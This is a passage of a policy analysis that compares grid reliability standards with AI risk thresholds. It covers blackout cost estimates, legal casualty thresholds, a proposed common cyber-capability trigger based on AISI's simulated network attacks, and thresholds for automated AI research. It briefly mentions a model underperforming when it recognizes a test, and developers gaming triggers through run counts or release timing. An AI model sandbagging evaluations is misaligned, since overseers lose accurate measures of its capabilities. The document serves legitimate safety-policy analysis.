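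GovAI also doubts that costly safeguards designed for this one scenario would reduce risk much. If a model let low-skilled criminals carry out a $100 billion attack on the grid, it would probably also let them do worse things in other fields, and those dangers should have triggered safeguards already. The most capable states may be able to mount such an attack without AI. Outside an active conflict, fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back, so the number of attempts limits the expected harm, and making the attack easier would have an unclear effect.

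The argument about states is the more fragile of the two because it depends on peace. In a war between major powers, states could abandon their restraint, and any help a model gave would then matter a great deal. AI agents may also become good at coordination, so the need for it may not hold attackers back for long.

GovAI finds that attacks causing $10 billion in damage are qualitatively easier to carry out and thinks they may provide more useful thresholds for triggering safeguards. It still considers the $100 billion scenario useful for understanding risks to infrastructure, including smaller ones. Accidental blackouts have already caused damage on the $10 billion scale, so evaluators can also compare the lower figure with real events.

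### From dollars to megawatt-hours

To convert the $100 billion into grid units, one needs to know how much electricity the blackout would leave undelivered. Americans use about 1.36 kilowatts each on average, if factories, shops and offices are included. A week has 168 hours, so:

Energy lost = 100 million people × 1.36 kW × 168 hours ≈ 23 million megawatt-hours

Cost per megawatt-hour = $100 billion ÷ 23 million ≈ $4,400

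The figure of 1.36 kilowatts per person is slightly high. American utilities sold 3,874 million megawatt-hours in 2023, a figure that *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses to price AI disaster scenarios. Across about 335 million people, that is an average of 1.32 kilowatts each. The people who lost power in the 2003 blackout had been using about 1.24 kilowatts each, and the average in the Northeast and the industrial Midwest is about 1.17. Using 1.17 kilowatts would raise the cost to about $5,100 per megawatt-hour, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

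At the $4,400 rate, California's $1 billion threshold equals one million people losing power for a week. Their combined demand would be about 1,360 megawatts, which is Category 2 on NERC's scale. The $10 billion attack equals ten million people losing power for a week. The $200 billion at the low end of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would mean a week without power for 200 million people, more than half the country. OpenAI uses both this definition and California's, which differ by a factor of at least 200.

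### Lloyd's and the cost of the same blackout

Eleven years before GovAI, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated a much higher cost for a similar hypothetical attack. In Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), malware damages 50 generators and cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. Power returns to about half the area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. The average outage lasts 3.8 days, or almost 14 days in the most extreme version, in which the attack damages 100 generators.

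| Version | Energy lost | Direct losses | Lost GDP over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 9.9 million MWh | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Middle | 21 million MWh | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 36 million MWh | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The energy figures come from Lloyd's technical appendix. For the mildest version, the appendix gives 9.9 million megawatt-hours, while the main report gives 7.2 million. The main report's figure is probably a mistake, since only 9.9 million makes the direct loss per megawatt-hour nearly the same in all three versions.

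The middle version loses slightly less energy than GovAI's scenario, but its five-year cost is more than five times as high. Much of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. Lloyd's direct losses are the sales that power companies and other businesses would have made during the outage. The five-year figure compares the whole US economy with a forecast in which the attack never happened, so it includes the slump after the attack.

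The cost assigned to a lost megawatt-hour determines how large an attack has to be to do $100 billion of damage:

| Source of the rate | Cost per MWh | Outage for 100 million people that costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI's scenario | $4,400 | One week |
| Lloyd's, direct losses | $6,200 | Five days |
| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | $10,000 | Three days |
| Lloyd's, five-year GDP | $25,000 | 30 hours |

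Lloyd's rates are in 2015 dollars, and prices have risen by more than a third since, so its figures would be even further from GovAI's today. A $100 billion attack lasts a week under one counting rule and a little over a day under another. Any AI threshold in dollars has the same ambiguity unless it specifies which losses count and for how long.

Lloyd's figures look too high. The blacked-out region produces 32 percent of US output, which in 2015 was about $16 billion a day. Over 3.8 days that comes to about $60 billion, nearly the same as the direct loss in the mildest version. The estimate therefore in effect assumes that the whole region produces nothing during the outage and never makes up the lost output, although businesses with backup generators keep operating in Lloyd's own scenario. The five-year figure is about four times the direct loss. It assumes that exports from the affected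 area stop and that consumption and labor productivity there fall by half for as long as the outage lasts. Cambridge's scenario for Great Britain has a similar gap between direct and five-year losses. The research consortium ITRC gives losses to economic sectors of £11.6 billion to £85.5 billion, and five-year GDP losses of £49 billion to £442 billion.

GovAI's rate seems more reasonable. It comes to about $143 per person per day, a little over half of what the average American now produces in a day.

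Lloyd's stressed that scenarios are not predictions, but it judged events of this kind to be well within the one-in-200-year risk that insurers must be able to survive. Its scenario therefore has a rough likelihood as well as a severity. The Council on Foreign Relations called the scenario plausible, but Johansmeyer (2025), writing about attacks meant to cause unrest through blackouts, argues that one on such a scale would be extremely difficult and that past cases suggest much milder consequences than people fear.

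### Why a longer blackout doesn't cost proportionally more

All these conversions multiply energy by a fixed rate, but the rate changes as a blackout goes on. Lloyd's used Austrian survey estimates of the value of lost load, shown here per megawatt-hour:

| Customer | 4-hour outage | 12-hour outage | 48-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and wholesalers | $80,980 | $46,130 | $37,080 |
| Manufacturers | $7,990 | $4,320 | $3,140 |
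| Households | $1,700 | $1,830 | $2,210 |

The first hour of a blackout does businesses the most damage. Machines stop mid-batch, and restarting them takes time however short the outage. Lloyd's cites a two-minute outage in Taiwan in 1997 that cost $11 million, mostly at one plastics factory. A blackout in downtown Auckland in 1998 lasted two months, more than 40,000 times as long, but cost only about five times as much. The two events differed in many other ways, but an estimate based on duration alone would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

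For households, the cost per hour instead rises over time, because food spoils and homes get too hot or too cold. Some public services also fail only after a delay. In Lloyd's scenario, phone networks shut down after several hours on batteries, hospital generators break down, and about a week in, a chemical leak into the water supply makes 10,000 people ill. The total cost per hour may therefore fall over the first two days and rise again later, particularly if people start dying.

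Lloyd's method can't show any such rise. Hardly any estimates exist for outages longer than 48 hours, so the method applies the 48-hour value to the entire blackout. Its direct losses therefore come to about $6,200 per megawatt-hour in every version, and its $223 billion for the extreme case uses the 48-hour value for a two-week outage.

Lloyd's cites research estimating that power interruptions cost the United States about $96 billion a year, with two thirds of that from interruptions of five minutes or less. The annual total is nearly as much as GovAI's $100 billion catastrophe, but none of these interruptions would meet a threshold that counts single incidents.

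### The definitions applied to two real blackouts

The Northeast blackout of August 2003 and the Texas blackouts of February 2021 show how the AI definitions would work. Suppose an AI model had shut down the power in each case without meaningful human oversight, so that the event would fall under California's law.

If everyone affected by the 2003 blackout had been without power for a day, the lost energy would have been about 1.5 million megawatt-hours. The estimated US cost of $4 billion to $10 billion then comes to $2,700 to $6,700 per megawatt-hour, or roughly $5,000 to $12,000 in today's prices. GovAI's rate is a little lower, as expected for a longer outage.

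Very little of that cost was property damage. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated at the time that workers and investors lost $4.2 billion in income, and that spoiled goods cost between $380 million and $940 million. The blackout would therefore probably fall short of $1 billion under California's property test. The utilities spent another $1 billion to $2 billion, and a court might count some of that as property damage.

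Whether the 2003 blackout exceeded the casualty threshold depends on how deaths are counted. In 2012, the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the number expected and estimated about 90 extra deaths. That is above the figure of 50 in California's SB 53, and it covers only one city. But the estimate is statistical, so nobody can identify the 90 people, and most of them died of ordinary diseases. SB 53 has no rule on whether such deaths count.

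Texas is a clearer case. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm, about two thirds of them to cold. Some of these people would have died even with the power on, but the outages meet the threshold if they caused 51 of the 246 deaths, about one in five. Insurers' losses were roughly $10 billion, much of it for burst pipes, so the outages would have to account for only a little over a tenth of that to pass $1 billion in property damage.

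The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated soon afterward that the freeze and outages would cost the state $80 billion to $130 billion in direct and indirect losses. At GovAI's rate, the blackout alone would account for only about $6 billion of that, even if operators had kept their peak cut of 20,000 megawatts in place for the full 70 hours and 1.4 million megawatt-hours had been lost. The cold caused much of the remaining damage directly, but losing power in a freeze is also far more harmful than losing it in mild weather. A disaster can therefore reach $100 billion even if far fewer than 100 million people lose power, so lost megawatt-hours are a poor predictor of dollar losses in extreme weather.

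| Definition | Northeast, 2003 | Texas, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| California: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Only if statistical deaths count | Yes |
| California: over $1 billion in property | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI's Governance Framework: $1 billion in losses | Yes, if lost business counts | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Probably not |
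| Google: "severe scale" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic | No threshold for cyberattacks | No threshold for cyberattacks |

The $243 billion in Lloyd's scenario is entirely lost output, which California's financial test leaves out. A court would instead have to add up the value of the 50 damaged generators, spoiled food and looted goods. The attack would probably still qualify because of the deaths.

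In GovAI's scenario, people misuse a model to help them attack the grid. Even a $100 billion blackout caused this way would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

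## A proposed common threshold for AI cyber capability

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced models with strong hacking skills sixteen days apart. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no requirements. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum threshold that all developers would share, with one agreed way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

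The proposal estimates how much harm a capable model would add in a year, then picks a test result that should trigger safeguards. The link between these two steps is weaker than one might expect.

### Estimating the added harm

The authors apply the expected-harm formula to each type of attack separately:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × average harm per success

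The harm a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

The authors start their estimate for a world without AI from a figure by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure draws on British and American victim surveys, extrapolated worldwide, and on global security spending. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and reputational damage. The authors treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

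They then divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack by five tiers of attacker, and estimate what public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add:

| Attackers | Typical attacks | Harm without AI | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | Phishing, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Tier 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
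| Tier 4 | Attacks through unknown flaws or software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Tier 5 | Attacks on infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The calculation for ransomware against large companies, for example, starts with an assumed 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. The model is assumed to lead to 10 percent more attempts, and 60 percent of these extra attempts are assumed to succeed because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten runs. The resulting 3,000 extra successes would cost $12 billion.

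This calculation does not include any benefit to existing attackers from the model. If their success rate also rose from 50 to 60 percent, the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to defenders, although AI can help companies find and fix flaws. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

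### What 1.5 percent of public access means

The added harm also depends on who can use the model, so the proposal multiplies it by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public online interface. It is 2 when anyone can download the model's weights, since users can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards. Filters that block dangerous requests lower the factor to between 0.45 and 0.6. Under trusted access, where the developer vets its customers, the factor ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled criminals to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate companies.

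To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, the figure in California's SB 53, a developer would have to cut exposure to:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5 percent of public access

The same division gives about 7 percent if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, and 0.7 percent if it costs $1 trillion.

The authors acknowledge that only the $500 billion and the simulated-attack scores come from outside evidence. They guessed the number of attempts, the harm per success, the extra attempts due to AI and every exposure factor, and they chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion. They also have two estimates of how often Mythos Preview would succeed against a large company, and they don't resolve the difference. The simulation gives 60 percent, and multiplying the chances for each stage of an attack gives 8.4 percent.

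Their finding that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion a year is nevertheless fairly robust. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion, their other guesses would have to be almost 14 times too high to change that finding. But $1 billion is only 0.2 percent of the $500 billion baseline, so almost any popular tool that helps criminals a little would add more than that.

The finding about trusted access is much weaker. The paper's central estimate is $0.32 billion a year, well below the limit. If vetting let through 2 percent of the exposure to the two lowest tiers, instead of the 0.1 to 0.5 percent assumed in the paper, the total would be nearly $1.2 billion. A developer's compliance would therefore depend on how often its vetting fails, which outsiders can't check without access to the company's records.

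The calculation also does little to show which models are dangerous. By the authors' figures, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, because most of it comes from phishing and fraud, which the simulation does not measure. Such a model would need exposure below 2 percent, close to the 1.5 percent for Mythos Preview. The authors say their trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed, and their numbers support this. The dollar figures therefore give no reason to set the trigger at any particular score.

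### A yearly total against a limit for one incident

California's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total for all attacks. The authors acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference. The two figures measure different things, as grid planners' event-days and event-hours do.

In the risk model, phishing adds $19.2 billion in damage a year through 1.92 million thefts of about $10,000 each, all far below California's $1 billion limit. Only the two types of attack in tier 5 average more than $1 billion in damage per success. With the paper's inputs, the AI model adds about 0.0026 such successes a year, or one every 380 years. Attacks through software suppliers average $500 million, so some could also exceed $1 billion. The AI model adds one supplier attack roughly every three years.

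The same inputs imply that about seven attacks costing $3 billion or more succeed every year without AI. That seems more than the public record supports, so the estimates for the rarest and worst attacks may be badly wrong. These estimates have little effect on a yearly total, which is mostly phishing and fraud, but a limit on single incidents would depend on them almost entirely.

### The 32-step attack

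The proposed trigger uses The Last Ones, a test that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, built the test. A model must complete all 32 steps of the attack without help. Under the proposal, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model's rate of full completions is distinguishable from zero.

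The proposal sets the budget at 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, because models get further with more. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved progress by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. The proposal also fixes the harness, the software through which a model issues commands, because the harness can change how models compare. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consultancy's ranking of models no longer held once inexpensive attack software was added. Real attackers, however, can choose their own tools and budget.

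Anterola and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

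Some of these counts need qualification. According to AISI, only five of the Opus 4.5 runs went up to 100 million tokens. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* explains that Mythos Preview first scored three out of ten, and that a newer version of the model scored six. The same report gives GPT-5.5 three completions, while the two in the table come from OpenAI's own document on the model.

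### Why one success is enough

The trigger applies to the lower end of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval, not to the raw score. This is meant to keep the trigger from depending on a single lucky run. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten give a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 56 percent. The lower end is above zero, so GPT-5.5 crosses the threshold.

Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero adds no protection, because it is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, however many runs there are. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25 percent. The rule therefore requires only one full completion, even though it was meant to guard against relying on a single run.

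Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 5 percent would provide real protection. That takes three successes in ten runs, so GPT-5.5 would meet the threshold on AISI's count but not on OpenAI's. The proposal does not use such a number because someone would have to defend it, whereas the line between never and once is harder to dispute.

For a safety trigger, one success is arguably enough, since an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The more serious error is missing a capable model. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 31 percent, yet the paper lists the success rates of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5 percent. A model with a true rate of 5 percent would fail all ten runs about 60 percent of the time, and it would take 59 runs to be 95 percent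 sure of seeing it succeed at least once.

The proposal requires developers to fix the number of runs in advance but doesn't specify the number. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would choose a small one. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough. A shared rule could use this method, provided the developer doesn't control when to stop.

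### No number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they could not defend a number. For cybercrime, researchers can correct a wrong estimate using records of attempts, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no data for any of the three terms in the formula, and any number would be expert opinion that nobody could check against events.

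The tests are also inadequate. Written questions about planning an attack have become too easy for the best models, and there is no agreed test for the later stages, which depend on materials and hands-on skill. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so help with an early one may change little. If attackers already succeeded at planning 80 percent of the time, perfect help with planning could raise their overall chance of success by at most a quarter.

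Trials that cover most of the process come closest to providing the evidence needed for the proposed threshold. Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's scores on such a task and set its warning level at a twofold improvement. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance. A model may also underperform if it recognizes the test.

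The authors describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would reach the threshold only if it helped substantially at the hard physical stages. The authors warn that laboratory automation and specialized biological software are already making those stages easier, so the barriers may not last.

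### A speed limit for automated research

For AI that automates AI research, the proposed threshold is based on the speed of progress rather than expected harm, because nobody can yet say how the harm would come about. A company crosses it if its models improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months.

The figure reconciles two existing thresholds. Anthropic's policy refers to progress at twice the normal rate, which yields one extra year of progress over a year. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months." If that means three months, the extra progress is four times a quarter of a year, or one year.

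The measure of progress is an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

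The two company thresholds match only at three months. A company whose models improved at four times the trend for a full year would gain three extra years of progress, which is far past Anthropic's threshold, but it would never cross the shared one. The shared threshold is meant as a floor that every company could accept, which explains why it is lenient, but it leaves a great deal of acceleration uncovered.

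The measure also does not show whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company might instead have bought more computing power. The authors reply that faster progress raises other risks whatever its cause. Companies could also lower their measured speed by delaying a release, so auditors would need to know when a model became available internally.

### When models pass the test

Epoch can add new benchmarks to its index as models master the old ones. The cyber trigger depends on a single test, and AISI had to follow that test with harder ones within months.

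On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and designing, building and securing it took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

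| Model | Networks compromised | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models had their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might have detected the attack. Still, the institute considered the results support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. The results bear on the part of OpenAI's definition of Critical about attacking hardened targets with only a general goal.

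Anterola and colleagues foresaw that one trigger would not be enough. They outlined higher levels for models that find unknown flaws on their own and for models that break into hardened networks unaided. In July they thought that AI systems had reached the first level, at least for open-source software, but not the second. They set no passing score for either, so the proposal had no numerical threshold to apply when a model broke into Zero Energy a few months later.

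The original trigger would still be valid as a minimum. A model that can take over a weakly defended network is just as dangerous when other models can do it too, and the test can still distinguish between models from smaller developers. The test would be especially useful for models with downloadable weights, which developers cannot recall. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI has since found narrower gaps.

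However, the test no longer separates frontier models. Mythos Preview completed the 32 steps in six of ten runs, and a model that compromises a hardened network every time would presumably complete them almost every time. Both would trigger the same "enhanced safeguards," which the proposal does not specify. A trigger that every new frontier model sets off cannot be used to determine how much protection a particular model needs.

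Evaluators could keep adding harder tests, and some existing ones remain unsolved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the security firm's Hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its Elite ones. The difficulty labels are not very reliable, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved a smaller share of the Easy challenges (14 percent) than of the Hard ones.

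Building tests also takes time. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 it had estimated eight months. At the faster rate, task length would slightly more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

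Results from both networks suggest that counting only full completions gives too little warning. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes to success in every completed run, with no test result in between. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 was completing half the steps two months before any model finished. A shared threshold could use partial progress as an earlier trigger, which would give developers time to prepare safeguards.

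If regulators moved the trigger to a harder simulated network each time models mastered the last one, companies could release models with more and more hacking ability without safeguards. A higher trigger would make sense if companies' real defenses had improved enough to make the old skills harmless, but a model's score on a simulated network is no evidence of that.

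## What carries over from grid standards to AI thresholds, and what does not

The table compares the eight cases on the five requirements of an auditable threshold.

| Case | Unit | Number | Counting rule | Test method | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance scales | Megawatts or share of load | Stated for every level | Detailed, including minimum durations | Operators' instruments | Mostly other operators |
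| One day in ten years | Days with a shortage | 0.1 a year | Differs between studies | Simulation with disputed inputs | In Texas, the state regulator |
| N-1 exception | Megawatts cut on purpose | 75 | Total load, whoever owns it | Simulation of each failure | Auditors, NERC and FERC |
| Grid security rules | Megawatts and kilovolts | 1,500 and 500, among others | Shared computer systems, 15-minute effect | Rated capacity and engineering analysis | Auditors, whose findings stay secret |
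| Company definitions | Mostly adjectives | Only OpenAI, twice | Baselines differ | Company judgment | The company |
| State laws | Casualties and property losses | 50 people, $1 billion | Single incident | None | Mostly self-reporting |
| $100 billion grid attack | Dollars | 100 billion | Changes the answer several-fold | No single skill to test | Nobody |
| Common cyber threshold | Completed simulated attacks | One | Number of runs left open | A fixed 32-step test | Anyone with access to the model |

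All four grid cases use a number with a physical unit, and most disputes about them concerned the counting rule or the simulation assumptions. Among the AI cases, the state laws specify an amount of harm but no test of whether a model could cause it. The common cyber threshold has a test, but the harm estimate given for it doesn't justify setting the trigger at any particular score. A grid engineer can calculate how many megawatts customers lose when a line fails, but nobody can yet calculate how many more people are harmed when a model's score rises.

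### Severity scales

Scales for grading grid disturbances carry over best to AI, because they are applied after the event and so require no forecast. How useful they are depends on which harms an outsider could measure within weeks.

Losses from cyberattacks are the clearest candidate. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body, grades cyber events from 1 to 5 by the number of organizations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations and the total loss to those organizations, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The total includes interrupted business, incident response and extortion, but not regulatory fines or apology payments. Category 5 requires more than 136,000 organizations and more than £5 billion in losses.

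The centre grades only events that could cost more than £100 million, affect several organizations and leave enough data for a proper assessment, The Independent reported. It aims to publish a category within 30 days. A committee of experts estimates the loss from polling, interviews with victims and insurers, and comparison with earlier incidents, according to Computer Weekly. This is slower and less precise than metering lost load, but much faster than estimating deaths from the 2003 blackout, which took researchers nine years.

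A trial run showed why a counting rule is useful. The 2023 attack on the file transfer service MOVEit exposed the personal data of about 64 million people and made headlines around the world, but the centre put it only in category 2, Computer Weekly reported. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a faulty software update, was category 3. Since the trial, the centre has put the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op in category 2 and the one on Jaguar Land Rover in category 3, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*. The institute suggests that insurers or a government backstop could use a category to trigger payouts.

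The centre's grade measures harm regardless of cause, so it does not show whether an AI model contributed. The evidence for that is mostly in the developer's logs. A sensible AI scale would therefore have outsiders measure the loss and require the developer to disclose its model's part in any event above a set category. This would not work for harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which have no start date or recorded cost.

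Europe's grid companies also found that lost load was not enough to judge cyberattacks by. Under ENTSO-E and DSO Entity's *Supporting document CACS methodology*, whether a cyberattack is reportable depends on its potential impact, root cause, severity and gravity. Potential impact matters because intruders may be inside a control system for months before any customer loses power. An AI scale would need a similar category for dangerous events that have not yet hurt anyone.

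### Limits on likelihood

The one-day-in-ten-years criterion transfers much less well. Planners cannot check it directly either, but their simulations use decades of breakdown and weather records. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), this works for a power system because an assessor can map how its generators, lines and breakers connect and combine their failure rates, but nobody can split a neural network into parts with known failure rates.

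AI systems also change more quickly than the records accumulate. Further training can alter a model's behavior, and attackers adapt to defenses. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that assessors should estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as powers of ten, and avoid precise probabilities.

Waiting for evidence does not work for rare disasters. If a limit allows one event in 200 years, it would take about 600 years without an event to be 95 percent sure that the true rate was within the limit.

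### The case for AI risk thresholds anyway

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless make five arguments for stating limits on the likelihood and severity of AI harm:

- The limits concern harm to society directly, whereas a capability threshold may target a skill that turns out to be harmless.
- One unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company spend safety money consistently across cyber and biological risks.
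- A limit fixed to a decision makes it harder to produce a risk estimate and then ignore it.
- A company that sets the limit in advance cannot decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
- A limit on harm stays valid as technology changes, and leaves companies free to find cheaper safeguards.

They concede that risk estimates alone could make spending consistent. The argument about deciding in advance is the most persuasive, because the companies' frameworks leave so much to judgment after the test results arrive.

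Their four arguments against limits are also substantial. Risk estimation for AI is extremely hard, partly because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a developer cannot foresee every use or be responsible for all of them. A limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Finally, somebody has to make painful choices, such as how much a life is worth.

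Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company choose a risk limit, model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level would guide where the company sets its capability threshold. The limit could also have a direct but softer effect, such as requiring the company to notify its board or regulator, or to run extra tests.

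This is the right use for numbers as uncertain as these, but it leaves a loophole. Under this advice, a company could keep a capability threshold that is too high by its own estimates because the model is very beneficial or the estimates seem unreliable, and a company can nearly always claim one or the other. The advice works only if someone outside the company sees the estimate and the reason for overriding it.

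The scope of the limit matters as much as its size. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. Anyone setting an AI limit would likewise have to specify whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry. If twenty models each reach a limit of one event per century, the industry may cause one every five years.

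### What the 2026 survey adds

Ziosi and colleagues list the unsolved problems at each stage of managing frontier AI risk, several of which concern comparisons with a baseline. European transport regulators use a rule that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. AI developers share no such baseline, and some compare their models with competitors' latest releases. If each company accepts a small increase in risk over its rivals, total risk can keep rising even though each release looks acceptable.

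A missing safety margin is easier to fix. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should leave room for errors in testing, later improvements in a model and failed safeguards, but companies often set capability thresholds without a margin. Grid engineers routinely include one, such as the minimum reserves in the Texas standard.

Nobody has settled how to add different risks together, including whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable and how to weigh a cyber risk measured in dollars against a loss of rights that has no price. A threshold for one kind of harm avoids that problem, which is one reason to start with cyberattacks.

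### Pricing disasters that have not happened

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes getting better severity figures before a catastrophe by copying a US Treasury exercise on terrorism. Under a program created after the September 11 attacks, the government shares extreme terrorism losses with insurers. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond.

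The 2026 scenario combined a cargo plane exploding over data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. It specified the coordinates of the crash and assumed that cloud service would return within 168 hours. Insured losses in the exercise came to $14.6 billion, according to *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026). Losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion.

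For AI, the Treasury or another agency would write scenarios, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and insurers would price them. Carpenter and colleagues put the cost of the terrorism program at $4 million to $7 million a year. They acknowledge that AI disasters could be global and trigger one another, so a single narrow scenario might miss most of the damage. But they argue that insurers already estimate the kinds of loss that bioweapons and cyberattacks cause, and that insuring terrorism also looked hopeless in 2001.

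The exercise would help with the $100 billion grid attack, where estimates of the cost per lost megawatt-hour varied more than fivefold. If hundreds of insurers priced the same event under the same counting rule, their estimates would at least show how much of the spread is real disagreement. But insured losses leave out deaths and other losses that no policy covers. The terrorism program has also never paid a claim, so no real attack has tested the estimates.

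Insurers told to assume an attack happens don't have to estimate how likely it is. The Center for Strategic and International Studies report *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies the lack of data on the frequency and size of AI losses as the basic obstacle to pricing. It proposes a federal incident database modeled on aviation's reporting system. Such a database could complement attack scenarios, which can suggest how bad a rare event would be, by showing how often smaller events occur.

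### One safeguard at a time

The N-1 criterion transfers to AI better than the probabilistic limits because it starts from a list of failures instead of a forecast. An AI version could require that the probability of severe harm not exceed a stated ceiling when any single safeguard fails.

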